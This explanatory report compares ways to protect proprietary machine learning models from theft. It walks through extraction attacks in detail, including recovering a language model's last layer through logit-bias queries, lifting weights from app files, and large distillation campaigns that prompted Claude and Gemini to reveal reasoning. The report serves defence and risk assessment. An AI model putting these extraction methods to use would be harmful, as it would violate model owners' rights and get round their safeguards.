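# Protecting a proprietary machine learning model: cloud-hosted, split-model and encrypted on-device deployment compared

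## The three deployments and how to compare them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training. Finding good numbers can require lengthy data collection and expensive computing, but anyone who can read the file that stores them can copy it. A company that wants other people to use its model therefore has to decide where to keep the numbers. In cloud-hosted deployment, the company keeps them all on its own servers and answers requests over the network. In split-model deployment, it sends most of them to the customer's device and withholds the rest. In encrypted on-device deployment, it sends all of them in encrypted form, and the device decrypts them when it needs them.

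### A model made of fifteen numbers

The models are neural networks, which work in layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer as a function that turns a list of numbers *a* into *g*(*Aa* + *B*). *A* is a table of learned numbers, the weights; *B* is a shorter list of learned numbers, the biases; and *g* is a fixed non-linear step, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. People usually call *A* and *B* together "the weights". The architecture is the rest of the design, such as the number of layers and the width of each.

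A toy network classifies an animal as a cat, a dog or a bird from two measurements. All its biases are zero, and the three rows of weights in its first layer are (1, −1), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1). For the measurements (2, 1), multiplying and adding along each row gives 1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into (1, 2, 0). This is a hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next.

The last layer has one row for each possible answer: (1, 1, 0) for cat, (2, 0, 1) for dog and (−1, 0.5, 2) for bird. Multiplying the hidden state by these rows gives scores, called logits, of 3, 2 and 0. A final fixed step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities are about 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for bird, so the network answers "cat". Running a trained model on an input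 in this way is called inference.

The whole model is fifteen numbers, six in the first layer and nine in the last. Commercial models can have billions, but they have the same parts. In a language model, the last layer has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, and the model runs again for each token it generates.

### What sits where, and what crosses the network

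In a cloud-hosted deployment, all fifteen numbers stay on the owner's server. The client sends (2, 1) and gets back "cat", perhaps with the probabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the commercial form, in which customers typically pay per query and see the inputs and outputs but not the architecture or weights.

In a split model, the client holds some of the layers and the owner withholds the rest. If the owner withholds the last layer, the client holds the six weights of the first layer, computes the hidden state (1, 2, 0) and sends it to the server, which holds the other nine weights and returns the answer. The raw measurements never leave the device, but the hidden state computed from them does. The withheld part can instead run on the customer's own device inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area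 of the processor whose memory the rest of the device is not supposed to be able to read.

Engineers also split models for reasons other than secrecy. Huang and Qiao (2020), in *Exploring Distributed DNNs for the mobile web*, divided networks layer by layer between a phone's browser and a nearby server to save time and battery. In one of their designs, the phone runs the first layer and a small side branch. If the branch's prediction has high enough confidence, the phone uses it. Otherwise, the phone sends the first layer's output to the server for a more precise result. A split chosen for speed may leave most of the weights with the owner or hardly any, so a buyer can't judge how well a model is protected just from knowing that it is split.

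With encrypted on-device deployment, the model's owner sends all fifteen numbers to the client once, in encrypted form, and the device obtains a key. After that, no input or output has to cross the network. The weakness is that an ordinary processor can only multiply by numbers it can read, so during inference the decrypted weights exist somewhere on a machine that the model's owner does not control.

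| | Cloud-hosted | Split model | Encrypted on-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client holds | no weights | the shipped part, usually readable | all weights, encrypted until use |
| Owner keeps back | all weights | the withheld part | control over who gets the key |
| Crosses the network once | nothing | the shipped part | the encrypted weights and a key |
| Crosses for every request | input up, output down | hidden state up, output down | nothing |
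| Works offline | no | only if the withheld part runs in a TEE on the device | yes, once the device has the key |

### How web developers ran into the problem

Web developers faced this choice early because a browser hides very little from its user. In *Privacy of loaded Frozen Model*, Andrew Sigurdson (2018) asked the makers of TensorFlow.js, Google's library for running models in the browser, whether a visitor could retrieve a model that a web page had loaded. David Soergel replied that the model sits unencrypted in the browser's memory and that users can easily save it to disk. He wrote that models that had to stay confidential belonged on a server.

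Two years later the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, held a workshop on machine learning with more than 200 participants. In *Opportunities and Challenges for TensorFlow.js and beyond*, Jason Mayes said that large firms would not give away models they had spent so much time and money on, and called the lack of protection a big barrier to using browser models in real products. Putting the model on a server solves this problem, but users' data must then be sent to the server, and the privacy, speed and cost advantages of running the model in the browser are lost.

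The workshop organiser dontcallmedom opened a public thread, *Protecting ML models* (2020), in which Mayes wrote that many businesses offered their models through a cloud interface "mainly because" nobody could guarantee a model's security in a browser. Mayes put the cost of collecting specialised data in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and thought a robust model for a niche task could easily cost millions in all. Mayes's team heard requests for such security very frequently, which is good evidence that the demand existed. The thread is weaker evidence about why most firms use the cloud, because Mayes was an advocate of browser-based machine learning describing one library's users, and firms have other reasons to run servers, such as model size.

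All three deployments appear in that thread. Firms already had the cloud interface. Another contributor sketched a scheme modelled on copy protection for video, in which a licence server releases a key and the decrypted model runs where the web page's own code cannot access it. The organiser recorded that the live session had discussed split models as a middle way, with privacy-sensitive or delay-sensitive work on the client and some of the pieces most critical to the owner's intellectual property on the server. The organiser had found research on splitting a model's training but little on splitting its use, and asked for pointers.

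In its report on the workshop, the W3C noted that browsers had working copy protection for video but not for 3D game assets, and concluded that for models "this is not an easy-to-solve problem". It also worried that security and privacy researchers would be unable to inspect protected content inside the browser. W3C reviewers of the *Web Machine Learning Model Loader API* shared this concern when the idea came up again. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* goes further, stating that preventing people from seeing model weights is "not feasible on the client devices where Chrome runs". A firm that wants to ship protected weights has to look to native apps and special hardware.

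### Four measures

Latency is the time between giving the model an input and having a usable output. A cloud-hosted model adds a network round trip to every request. A shipped model avoids that but runs on a slower machine. It also makes the user wait at the start because, as Mayes explained, the browser has to download the model, load it into memory and run some data through it before it reaches full speed. The fastest deployment for the first request may therefore not be the fastest for later ones, so a fair comparison includes both latencies.

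Infrastructure cost is what the owner pays to keep the deployment running. A cloud service needs processors and memory for every request, so its cost grows with use. A fully shipped model needs little more than a network for distributing files, because the customer supplies the chip and the electricity. The cost of a split model falls in between and depends on how much computation the withheld part contains.

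Engineering effort is the work of building and maintaining the deployment, and people tend to underestimate the maintenance. Sending a request to a server is routine, unlike splitting a network in two, managing keys, or supporting the protected hardware of many different phones. Some of that harder work has to be repeated for every new version of the model.

User privacy and the ability to work offline are not on this list because they are usually requirements that a deployment must meet. If a hospital forbids patient images from leaving its own machines, plain cloud hosting can be ruled out without any measurements.

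Resistance to extraction is how hard it is to obtain the model without permission. It is the main reason for the comparison and the hardest of the four criteria to quantify, because "the model" can mean two different things.

### Copying the weights and imitating the behaviour

A thief can take the weights themselves by breaking into a server or by reading them from a device's storage or memory. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also cites work that recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware running them.

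A thief can also copy the model's behavior without taking its weights. In this procedure, called distillation, the thief sends inputs to the model, records the outputs, and trains another model on the pairs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that the thief only needs to be able to send inputs and receive predictions. Knowing the original training data helps but is not essential, because the thief can generate artificial inputs and refine them based on the model's responses.

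The literature uses "model extraction" for both copying a model's weights and imitating its behaviour. NIST defines it as using queries to learn about a model's architecture and parameters, while Zhao and colleagues define it as replicating what the model does. A vendor who promises to "prevent extraction" may mean only one of these. Encryption, for instance, protects the weights, but the app still returns outputs, which are all an imitator needs. Any deployment must return outputs to be useful to customers, so none of the three can rule out imitation, though they can make it slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

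### How good is a stolen copy?

Jagielski and colleagues score copies on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy is right, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose the original gets 90 of 100 inputs right. A copy that reproduces all its answers, including the mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while a copy that gets everything right has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. Someone who wants a competing product would prefer the more accurate copy, but someone who wants to rehearse an attack, for example by searching in private for inputs that fool the original, needs fidelity. Both scores depend on the test inputs, since a copy that matches the original on ordinary photographs may give different answers on unusual ones.

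A copy is functionally equivalent to the original if the two agree on every possible input. An exact copy also has the same architecture and weights, which querying cannot establish. In the toy network, for example, doubling the first row of the first layer, from (1, −1) to (2, −2), and halving the first number in each row of the last layer changes the hidden state to (2, 2, 0). The logits are still 3, 2 and 0, and they stay the same for every other input too, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which of the two networks is running. To copy the owner's actual weights, the thief needs access to them or to the machine that uses them.

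An attacker can sometimes extract a functionally equivalent model using queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues did this for two-layer networks. They also proved that some other small networks would defeat any such attempt, because they output zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If each input number can take 256 values, as pixels do in a common image format, a network of this type only 30 units wide can force an attacker to make on the order of 256 to the tenth power queries, which is more than a million billion billion. NIST cites the same paper as showing that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in the worst case. But the theorem covers only the difficulty of checking whether two networks are equivalent, given the weights of both. These results concern worst cases built for the proofs, so an owner cannot assume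 that a commercial model resembles them. Most thieves would also settle for much less than equivalence.

Since imitation is always possible to some degree, it is useful to measure how much the exposed part of a split or shipped model helps an attacker beyond a query-only baseline, the best copy they could make from inputs and outputs alone. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses such a baseline to evaluate five published ways of hiding part of a model in a TEE while leaving the rest in the open. The attacker could use public pre-trained models, but the number of queries was limited to less than 1% of the number of training examples. For the baseline, the researchers hid the whole model and returned only the final label.

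Attacks on the partly hidden models produced copies 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the baseline copy, compared with 4.24 times when the entire model was exposed. The exposed part therefore gave the attacker roughly 85 to 90% of the improvement over the baseline that the entire model would have given. One of the five schemes hid only the final classification layer.

That is a bad result for splitting, but the ratios are large partly because of the set-up. The baseline attacker had few queries and saw only labels, so it made a poor copy, and almost any other result would look large by comparison. The restriction to labels was realistic for phones (the team checked 24 popular Android apps, and all of them returned only a label), but many cloud services return more. The cap on queries is harder to justify, because NIST cautions that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query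 limits and the detection of suspicious queries. With more queries, the baseline copy would improve and the ratios would shrink, even though the split model would be no safer. A baseline figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of queries, the form of the output and the public models the attacker could start from. If a copy made from queries alone is already good enough to compete with the original, hiding the weights protects very little in any of the three deployments.

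## Deciding what to protect and from whom

It is better to write a short statement of the asset, the attacker and the acceptable loss before comparing encryption schemes. Otherwise, the owner may end up well protected against a theft that would have done little harm. The asset is whatever would do harm if someone else had it. The attacker is a person with a particular kind of access. The acceptable loss cannot be "none", because every deployment permits some imitation.

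Three invented products show how much these statements can differ. Product A is an image classifier on a web page. It has 25 million weights in a 50 MB file, and its last layer uses about 2 million of them to turn a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes. Product B is a 10 MB model that checks a customer's face inside a banking app. Product C is a language model sold to a hospital that will not send data out. It has 8 billion weights in a 16 GB file. Its hidden state has 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so its last layer holds about 524 million weights.

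In any of the three deployments, the asset to protect could be the model's weights, its behaviour, its training data or the know-how of the people who built it. Know-how is the hardest to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that it is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. The choice of deployment doesn't protect know-how, and training data can stay with the owner in all three, so the choice mostly affects the weights and, to a lesser extent, how easily someone can imitate the model's behaviour.

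### Ranking attackers by access

A user with an account has the least access. This person can send inputs and read outputs, and may be one of millions.

Someone who installs an app on their own phone can do the same, and can also unpack the app and look through its files. If the model file is encrypted, they can run the app and search the phone's memory for the decrypted copy. Sun, Sun and colleagues often found it this way in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020). In *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider such attacks practical because the attacker controls the device. Watching a model run on another person's phone is much harder. Huang, Zheng and colleagues also caution that an attacker who gets a model file may not be able to recover a usable model from it, since some developers use their own encryption and file formats.

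A customer who owns the machine has more freedom than a phone user. The hospital that buys product C can replace the operating system, attach measuring instruments to the hardware and spend months on the work, without a network connection through which the model's owner might notice.

An insider at the owner's company, or an intruder in its network, may reach the original weights, training data and encryption keys together. This risk exists in every deployment because the owner always keeps a master copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote with RAND, reports 38 distinct routes of attack and covers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. With cloud hosting, the owner has to worry about account holders and intruders. Shipping the model adds everyone who holds a copy of the app or owns a machine that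 runs it.

An attacker who is blocked on one route can also try another. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker, Alice, who wants the model in a health app. She unpacks the app, but the developer has encrypted the model file. She searches the phone's memory, but the model runs only inside a TEE. She then examines the traffic between protected and ordinary memory, but the developer has shuffled it. Finally, she falls back on distillation, as any account holder could. Each defence makes the theft harder, so how many an owner needs depends on what the stolen model is worth to an attacker.

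### How much is a stolen model file worth?

Pete Warden, an engineer who has helped hundreds of teams ship machine learning products, thinks owners overestimate the risk of releasing a model file. Warden (2022), in *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP*, advises them to treat model files like compiled programs and training data like source code. Source code is very hard to recover from a compiled program, and Warden compares doing anything useful with a released model file to trying to "turn a hamburger back into a cow".

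Warden gives several reasons to think a copied model file is of limited use to a rival without the training data. A rival who ships the file is infringing copyright, and the owner can detect and challenge this, especially after planting a distinctive response in the model. The rival probably has different hardware and different users. The model will also need updating as the world changes, which is hard without the data behind it. Warden would find it quicker to copy most features from the training data alone than from all of the code without the data.

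Sun and colleagues take leaks much more seriously. They report that Face++, a Chinese vendor of face recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year to license its models for offline use, a fee that a thief would avoid. They also estimate that developing a comparable model would cost a thief $772,040: $725,000 for five engineers for a year at $145,000 each, $9,000 to label 750,000 face images at the lowest rate they quote, and $38,040 for a year of storage and computing.

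Salaries make up 94% of that total, so it depends mainly on the assumption that five engineers work for one year. It is also an estimate of what the thief saves, which may be very different from what the owner loses, since the owner loses no sale to a thief who would never have bought a licence. Sun and colleagues give only a rough figure for the owner's loss, at least $10,000 for each customer lost. Their numbers are also compatible with Warden's view of data, because at the highest labelling rate they quote, 84 cents per item, the same 750,000 labels would cost $630,000, nearly as much as the engineers.

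Their survey of Android apps is better evidence against Warden. Only 22% of the encrypted models they found were unique to one app, and one model for checking that a live person is in front of the camera appeared in 81 apps. Much of this reuse may be legitimate, since vendors sell the same model to many customers. The researchers also found 60 cases of different companies sharing a licence, which they considered suspicious but did not prove to be theft. The reuse shows that one unchanged file can serve dozens of businesses, at least for common tasks such as reading bank cards or finding faces. A thief who is content to use the finished model therefore does not need what went into making it. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built a tool that takes models from apps and reuses them. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%.

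Warden considers an established competitor that wants to keep improving a product and has a reputation to lose, whereas Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, consider a thief who wants a working model now and may be hard to find or sue. Some thieves do not want a product at all. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with models on the device, and warn that criminals could use a leaked face-check model to work out in private how to pass as someone else. Warden's argument is persuasive for a specialised product that needs constant updates, but it does not cover these criminals, because they need neither the training data nor later versions of the model.

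App makers disagree about this as well. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could do. A third thought, much like Warden, that malicious users might get some model data but could not put it to practical use.

Academic research on imitating models through queries supports Warden's emphasis on data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker's success depended mostly on having inputs similar to the original training data, and much less on choosing queries cleverly. In the paper's example, labeling CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, would cost about $2,400. An attacker with no real images needs 20 million artificial queries, and so saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker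 with 3,000 suitable images can pay up to 80 cents per query. An owner who sells access through the cloud can therefore make some attacks pointless by keeping the data private and charging even a little per query, though neither measure affects someone who copies the model file.

### When the model started from a public one

Many owners fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on their own data. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) found that most of the models it examined in Android apps came from a few popular public ones. Anyone can download the original weights, so only the changes made by fine-tuning are secret.

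That difference can be small. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracts each public weight from its fine-tuned version, keeps only the sign, and multiplies all the signs in a table of weights by one shared number. Suppose four public weights are 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.80, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.53, −0.21, 0.12 and 0.78. The differences are 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.02, and their average size is 0.02. Adding 0.02 where the sign is positive and subtracting it where the sign is negative gives 0.52, −0.22, 0.12 and 0.78, which is close to the fine-tuned weights. The method then adjusts the shared number so that the compressed model's logits match the fine-tuned model's more closely.

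Liu and colleagues tested this on language models with up to 70 billion weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, the public model Llama 2-7B scored 13.6, its fine-tuned chat version scored 22.7, and the version rebuilt from signs scored 20.2. Losses on other tests were mostly smaller. If product C's owner fine-tuned it from a public model, one sign for each of its 8 billion weights would take up about 1 GB, compared with 16 GB for the whole model. A thief could therefore get most of the owner's work by stealing only the signs. Their small file size doesn't necessarily make them easy to guess, because someone who has only the public model is still missing billions of them.

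Most imitators would fine-tune the public model the owner started from, using the outputs of the owner's model as training data. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) did this in *StolenLoRA* with image classifiers whose owners had fine-tuned them by adding a small set of new weights to a public model. After 10,000 queries about objects in photographs, the copy reached 94.5% of the original's accuracy if the attacker started from the same public model, but only 68.8% from a different one. In the paper's detailed results, the best figures are 96.6% with the same starting model and 76.1% with a different one, although the abstract suggests that the 96.6% holds even with different starting models.

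If the model file ships in readable form, its owner probably cannot hide which public model it was built on. *Smart App Attack* (2022) describes how an attacker can compare an app's model with public ones to identify its origin, and even tell which layers the developer left unchanged. An attacker who can only query the model cannot make that comparison, but may not need to know its origin. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) reports copying a question-answering model built on the public language model BERT. A copy that started from BERT scored 86.1 out of 100, and one that started from XLNet, a stronger public model, scored 89.2. A small network without either model's pre-training scored only 58.9 on the same kind of queries.

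When a model is built from a public one, a thief therefore gains less from stealing the file, because part of it was already public, and can make a better copy from queries alone. Both effects make hiding the weights less worthwhile. The owner's data and the improvement it brought may still be very valuable, so the statement should name these as the asset, rather than the full 16 GB file.

### Statements for the three products

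Suppose product A's owner trained it from scratch on photographs that the company paid people to label. Its statement could read:

> The assets to protect are the classifier's 25 million weights and the labelled photographs. The attacker may be any visitor to the web page, including a rival company. It is acceptable for a rival to imitate the classifier through queries, provided that this costs at least as much as labelling its own photographs, but it is not acceptable for a rival to obtain a complete copy of the weights.

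The last sentence matters immediately because a visitor can save whatever the browser loads. An owner who would tolerate such a copy, perhaps because the model will be out of date in six months, should say so here and avoid paying for protection.

For product B, the weights matter less than the accounts behind them:

The asset to protect is the reliability of the face check, and the attacker is a fraudster with a phone and a copy of the app. It is acceptable for the fraudster to learn the weights, provided that this knowledge alone is not enough to get into an account.

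This requires the bank to have another check, such as a password or a registered device. Otherwise, the bank would have to promise that nobody will ever extract or imitate a 10 MB model on a customer's phone. If the bank licensed the model from a vendor, the statement should also mention the vendor's other customers, since a leak from any of their apps would give the fraudster the same model.

Product C's owner cannot simply choose to keep everything on its own servers. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, note that regulations in healthcare and finance typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. If the owner fine-tuned a public model on medical text, the statement could read:

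> We want to protect the difference between the public weights and ours, and the medical text we trained them on. The attacker is an administrator at the hospital, or an intruder in its network, with full control of the machine. We accept that the hospital may train a small imitation for its own use, but no complete copy must reach another organisation within a year of release, by which time we expect to have replaced this version.

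The hospital has a reputation to protect and has signed a contract, which gives the model's owner a legal remedy that it lacks against an anonymous visitor to a web page. An intruder in the hospital's network would have much the same access to the machine as the hospital but would not be bound by the contract.

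## Serving the whole model from the cloud

Of the three products, product A is best suited to cloud hosting. If its owner moves the classifier from the web page to a server, visitors can no longer save the 50 MB file, so the ban on complete copies of the weights holds as long as the server is secure. Product B could also move if the bank accepts that the face check will need a connection and will send images of customers' faces over it. Product C can't move to the cloud because it has to stay in the hospital.

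### What the server returns

The model runs on the owner's machines behind an API, an interface through which other programs send requests and get answers. The owner chooses who may send requests and how often, what an answer contains, and what the server records.

For the measurements (2, 1), the toy network's server could return the label "cat" alone, the label with its probability of 0.705, all three probabilities, or the logits 3, 2 and 0. Returning all the probabilities reveals almost as much as returning the logits, because the probabilities hide only a constant added to every logit, which never changes the answer. For example, dividing 0.705 by 0.259 gives about 2.72, which is *e*, so anyone who sees the two probabilities can work out that the logit for cat is 1 higher than that for dog.

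Language model services return text, and some also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some have also offered a logit bias setting, which lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to make the model answer only "yes" or "no". Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the owner has to decide whether to show customers all of it, a summary or none.

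Accounts tie queries to a customer whom the owner can bill, limit or ban. Product A's visitors are anonymous, so its owner would have to count queries by network address or make people sign in. Under the statement for product A, imitation is acceptable if it costs as much as labelling fresh photographs, so the owner could base the query limit on the price of human labels. In the CIFAR-10 example from Shafran and colleagues, these cost about 4 cents each. At that price, a visitor limited to 100 photographs a day gets about $4 worth of labels, while one limited to 10,000 gets $400 worth and has a good reason to keep collecting them.

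Logs let the owner notice patterns that build up over weeks or across accounts. But they also contain customers' inputs, which an intruder could steal and which privacy rules may require the owner to delete, so the owner can rarely keep everything forever.

Nobody outside the company can read the weights without breaking in. The owner can replace the model for everyone at once or cut off a customer, neither of which is possible once someone has copied the model file. Anyone with an account can still observe the model's behaviour, and an interface that returns too much detail can also reveal some of the weights.

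### Recovering the last layer from its logits

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's public API for less than $20. The method works because a language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its hidden state.

Suppose a tiny language model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the rows of its last layer are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt that produces the hidden state (1, 2) gets the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), and one that produces (3, 1) gets (3, 1, 4, 5). A third prompt, with the hidden state (5, 5), gets (5, 5, 10, 5), which is twice the first list of logits plus the second. However many prompts an attacker tries, each new list will be a mixture of the first two, because the hidden state has only two numbers.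 The attacker can therefore work out the length of the hidden state from the logits alone.

In general, let *h* be the length of the hidden state and *l* the size of the vocabulary, so that the last layer *W* is an *l* × *h* table. Let *H* be the table whose columns are the hidden states from *n* prompts, and *Q* the table whose columns are the resulting logits. Then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen from it so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of *Q* is at most *h*. It equals *h* if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*, which is very likely once the attacker has tried at least *h* random prompts.

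Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list of logits is an exact mixture of others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far its columns spread out in each independent direction. Directions that come from the hidden state have large values and directions that come only from rounding have tiny ones, so the attacker sorts the values from largest to smallest and estimates the hidden dimension by counting those before the steepest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the drop came after 2,047 values. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models, and the estimate was right or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 rather than 768, because the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

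The attacker can also use the same table to recover the last layer, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. In the tiny model, writing the first two lists of logits side by side gives the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which are the true rows of the last layer multiplied by a two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). For a real model, the attacker gets *WG* in the same way, where *G* is an unknown invertible matrix with *h* rows and columns. Queries cannot fully determine *G*, because a model with the last layer *WG*, and with every hidden state multiplied by the inverse of *G*, would return the same logits. An attacker who can also see the hidden states does not have this problem, which matters when a company ships everything except the last layer.

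The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of logits, but OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users bias the logits. The bias could lift any token into the top five. Every log probability in a response has the same normalising term subtracted from it, so the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The researchers could therefore fill in a complete list of logits, four tokens per query.

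| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The team extracted the last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted it. With the best-fitting *G*, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised last layer on the open models.

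How much an owner loses this way depends on the model's shape. If product C ran in the cloud behind the same kind of interface, an attacker would need about 524 million logits, or 131 million queries at four logits each, to get a layer that holds under 7% of the weights. This method would extract nothing from product A, even if the product returned every logit. Product A has 1,000 classes and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so the rank of its logits cannot exceed 1,000 and does not reveal the hidden dimension.

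Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, which are non-linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. A model's width hints at its total size, which companies like to keep secret, but the last layer alone is not a working model. The result matters mostly because it disproved the assumption that someone who only sends queries cannot recover any of a commercial language model's weights.

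*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an attacker can closely imitate any low-rank language model from sampled text alone. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the vocabulary, the length of the text and the rank. Rank here refers to an enormous table that lists the probability of every possible continuation after every possible opening. A small last layer does not make that table low-rank, because the softmax and all the non-linear layers come in between. The theorem therefore does not show that anyone could steal a commercial model this way.

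### Closing the leak, and what it costs

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The simplest change is to remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, but some customers use the bias to control the model's output. A milder change is to forbid using the bias and seeing log probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because someone with only the bias can raise a token's logit step by step until the model picks that token. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major models no longer accept the specific queries used in the 2024 attack.

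An owner who keeps returning logits can add noise to them, but Boyle and colleagues show that this defence can easily fail. If the noise is the same for every prompt, the attack still works. If the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can repeat each prompt and average the logits, and in their tests the defence began to fail at around 40 repeats. Multiplying the logits by random factors ruined the model's output and still left the hidden dimension visible. They also tried sorting the noise so that the tokens kept their original order, but the sorted noise revealed the hidden dimension.

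In their own design, the noise depends on the last hidden state and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it out by repeating the prompt, and different prompts get unrelated noise. Before adding the noise, the server passes the logits through softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. This widens the gaps between the leading tokens, which makes it harder for the noise to reorder them. The version that withstood every attack they tried adds random amounts to a quarter of the logits.

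On Mistral-7B, an open language model, this version lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 57.78% to 56.55%. Noise without the softplus step lowered it by between 2.5 and 13 points. The softplus version changed the probabilities far more than the score. The total variation distance between the original and altered probabilities was 0.50, which means that on average half of the probability moved to other tokens. The tests barely measure this change, because a multiple-choice score depends on which answer ranks highest, and in the test of generated text the model nearly always picked its most likely token.

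Customers who ask for log probabilities usually want to know how confident the model is, and this defence would give them badly distorted numbers. Most owners would do better to return fewer but accurate numbers. Neither option stops anyone from collecting the model's answers.

### Distillation at industrial scale

An attacker can distill a model without access to its logits. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mostly targeted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and working through problems in several steps. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to grade answers,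 which produced scores for training another model, and to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore offers only partial protection, since an attacker can prompt the model to write out new reasoning.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, the count had reached 151 million exchanges for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Traffic may have surged in the summer, or Anthropic may have identified some of it late. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic now attributes such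 campaigns to seven laboratories based in China.

Other companies report similar extraction attempts. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). The News adds that DeepSeek employees had allegedly reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google attributes extraction attempts to companies and researchers around the world, so a model owner should not plan only for Chinese laboratories.

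A distiller can copy a chosen skill with thousands of answers rather than millions. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. At the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, a single account would collect 5,000 answers in about six days. According to Reuters, even the large campaigns cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the distiller still needs a lot of computing power to train the copy.

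### How much did the Chinese models owe to it?

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), sided with the American companies in a joint advisory. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

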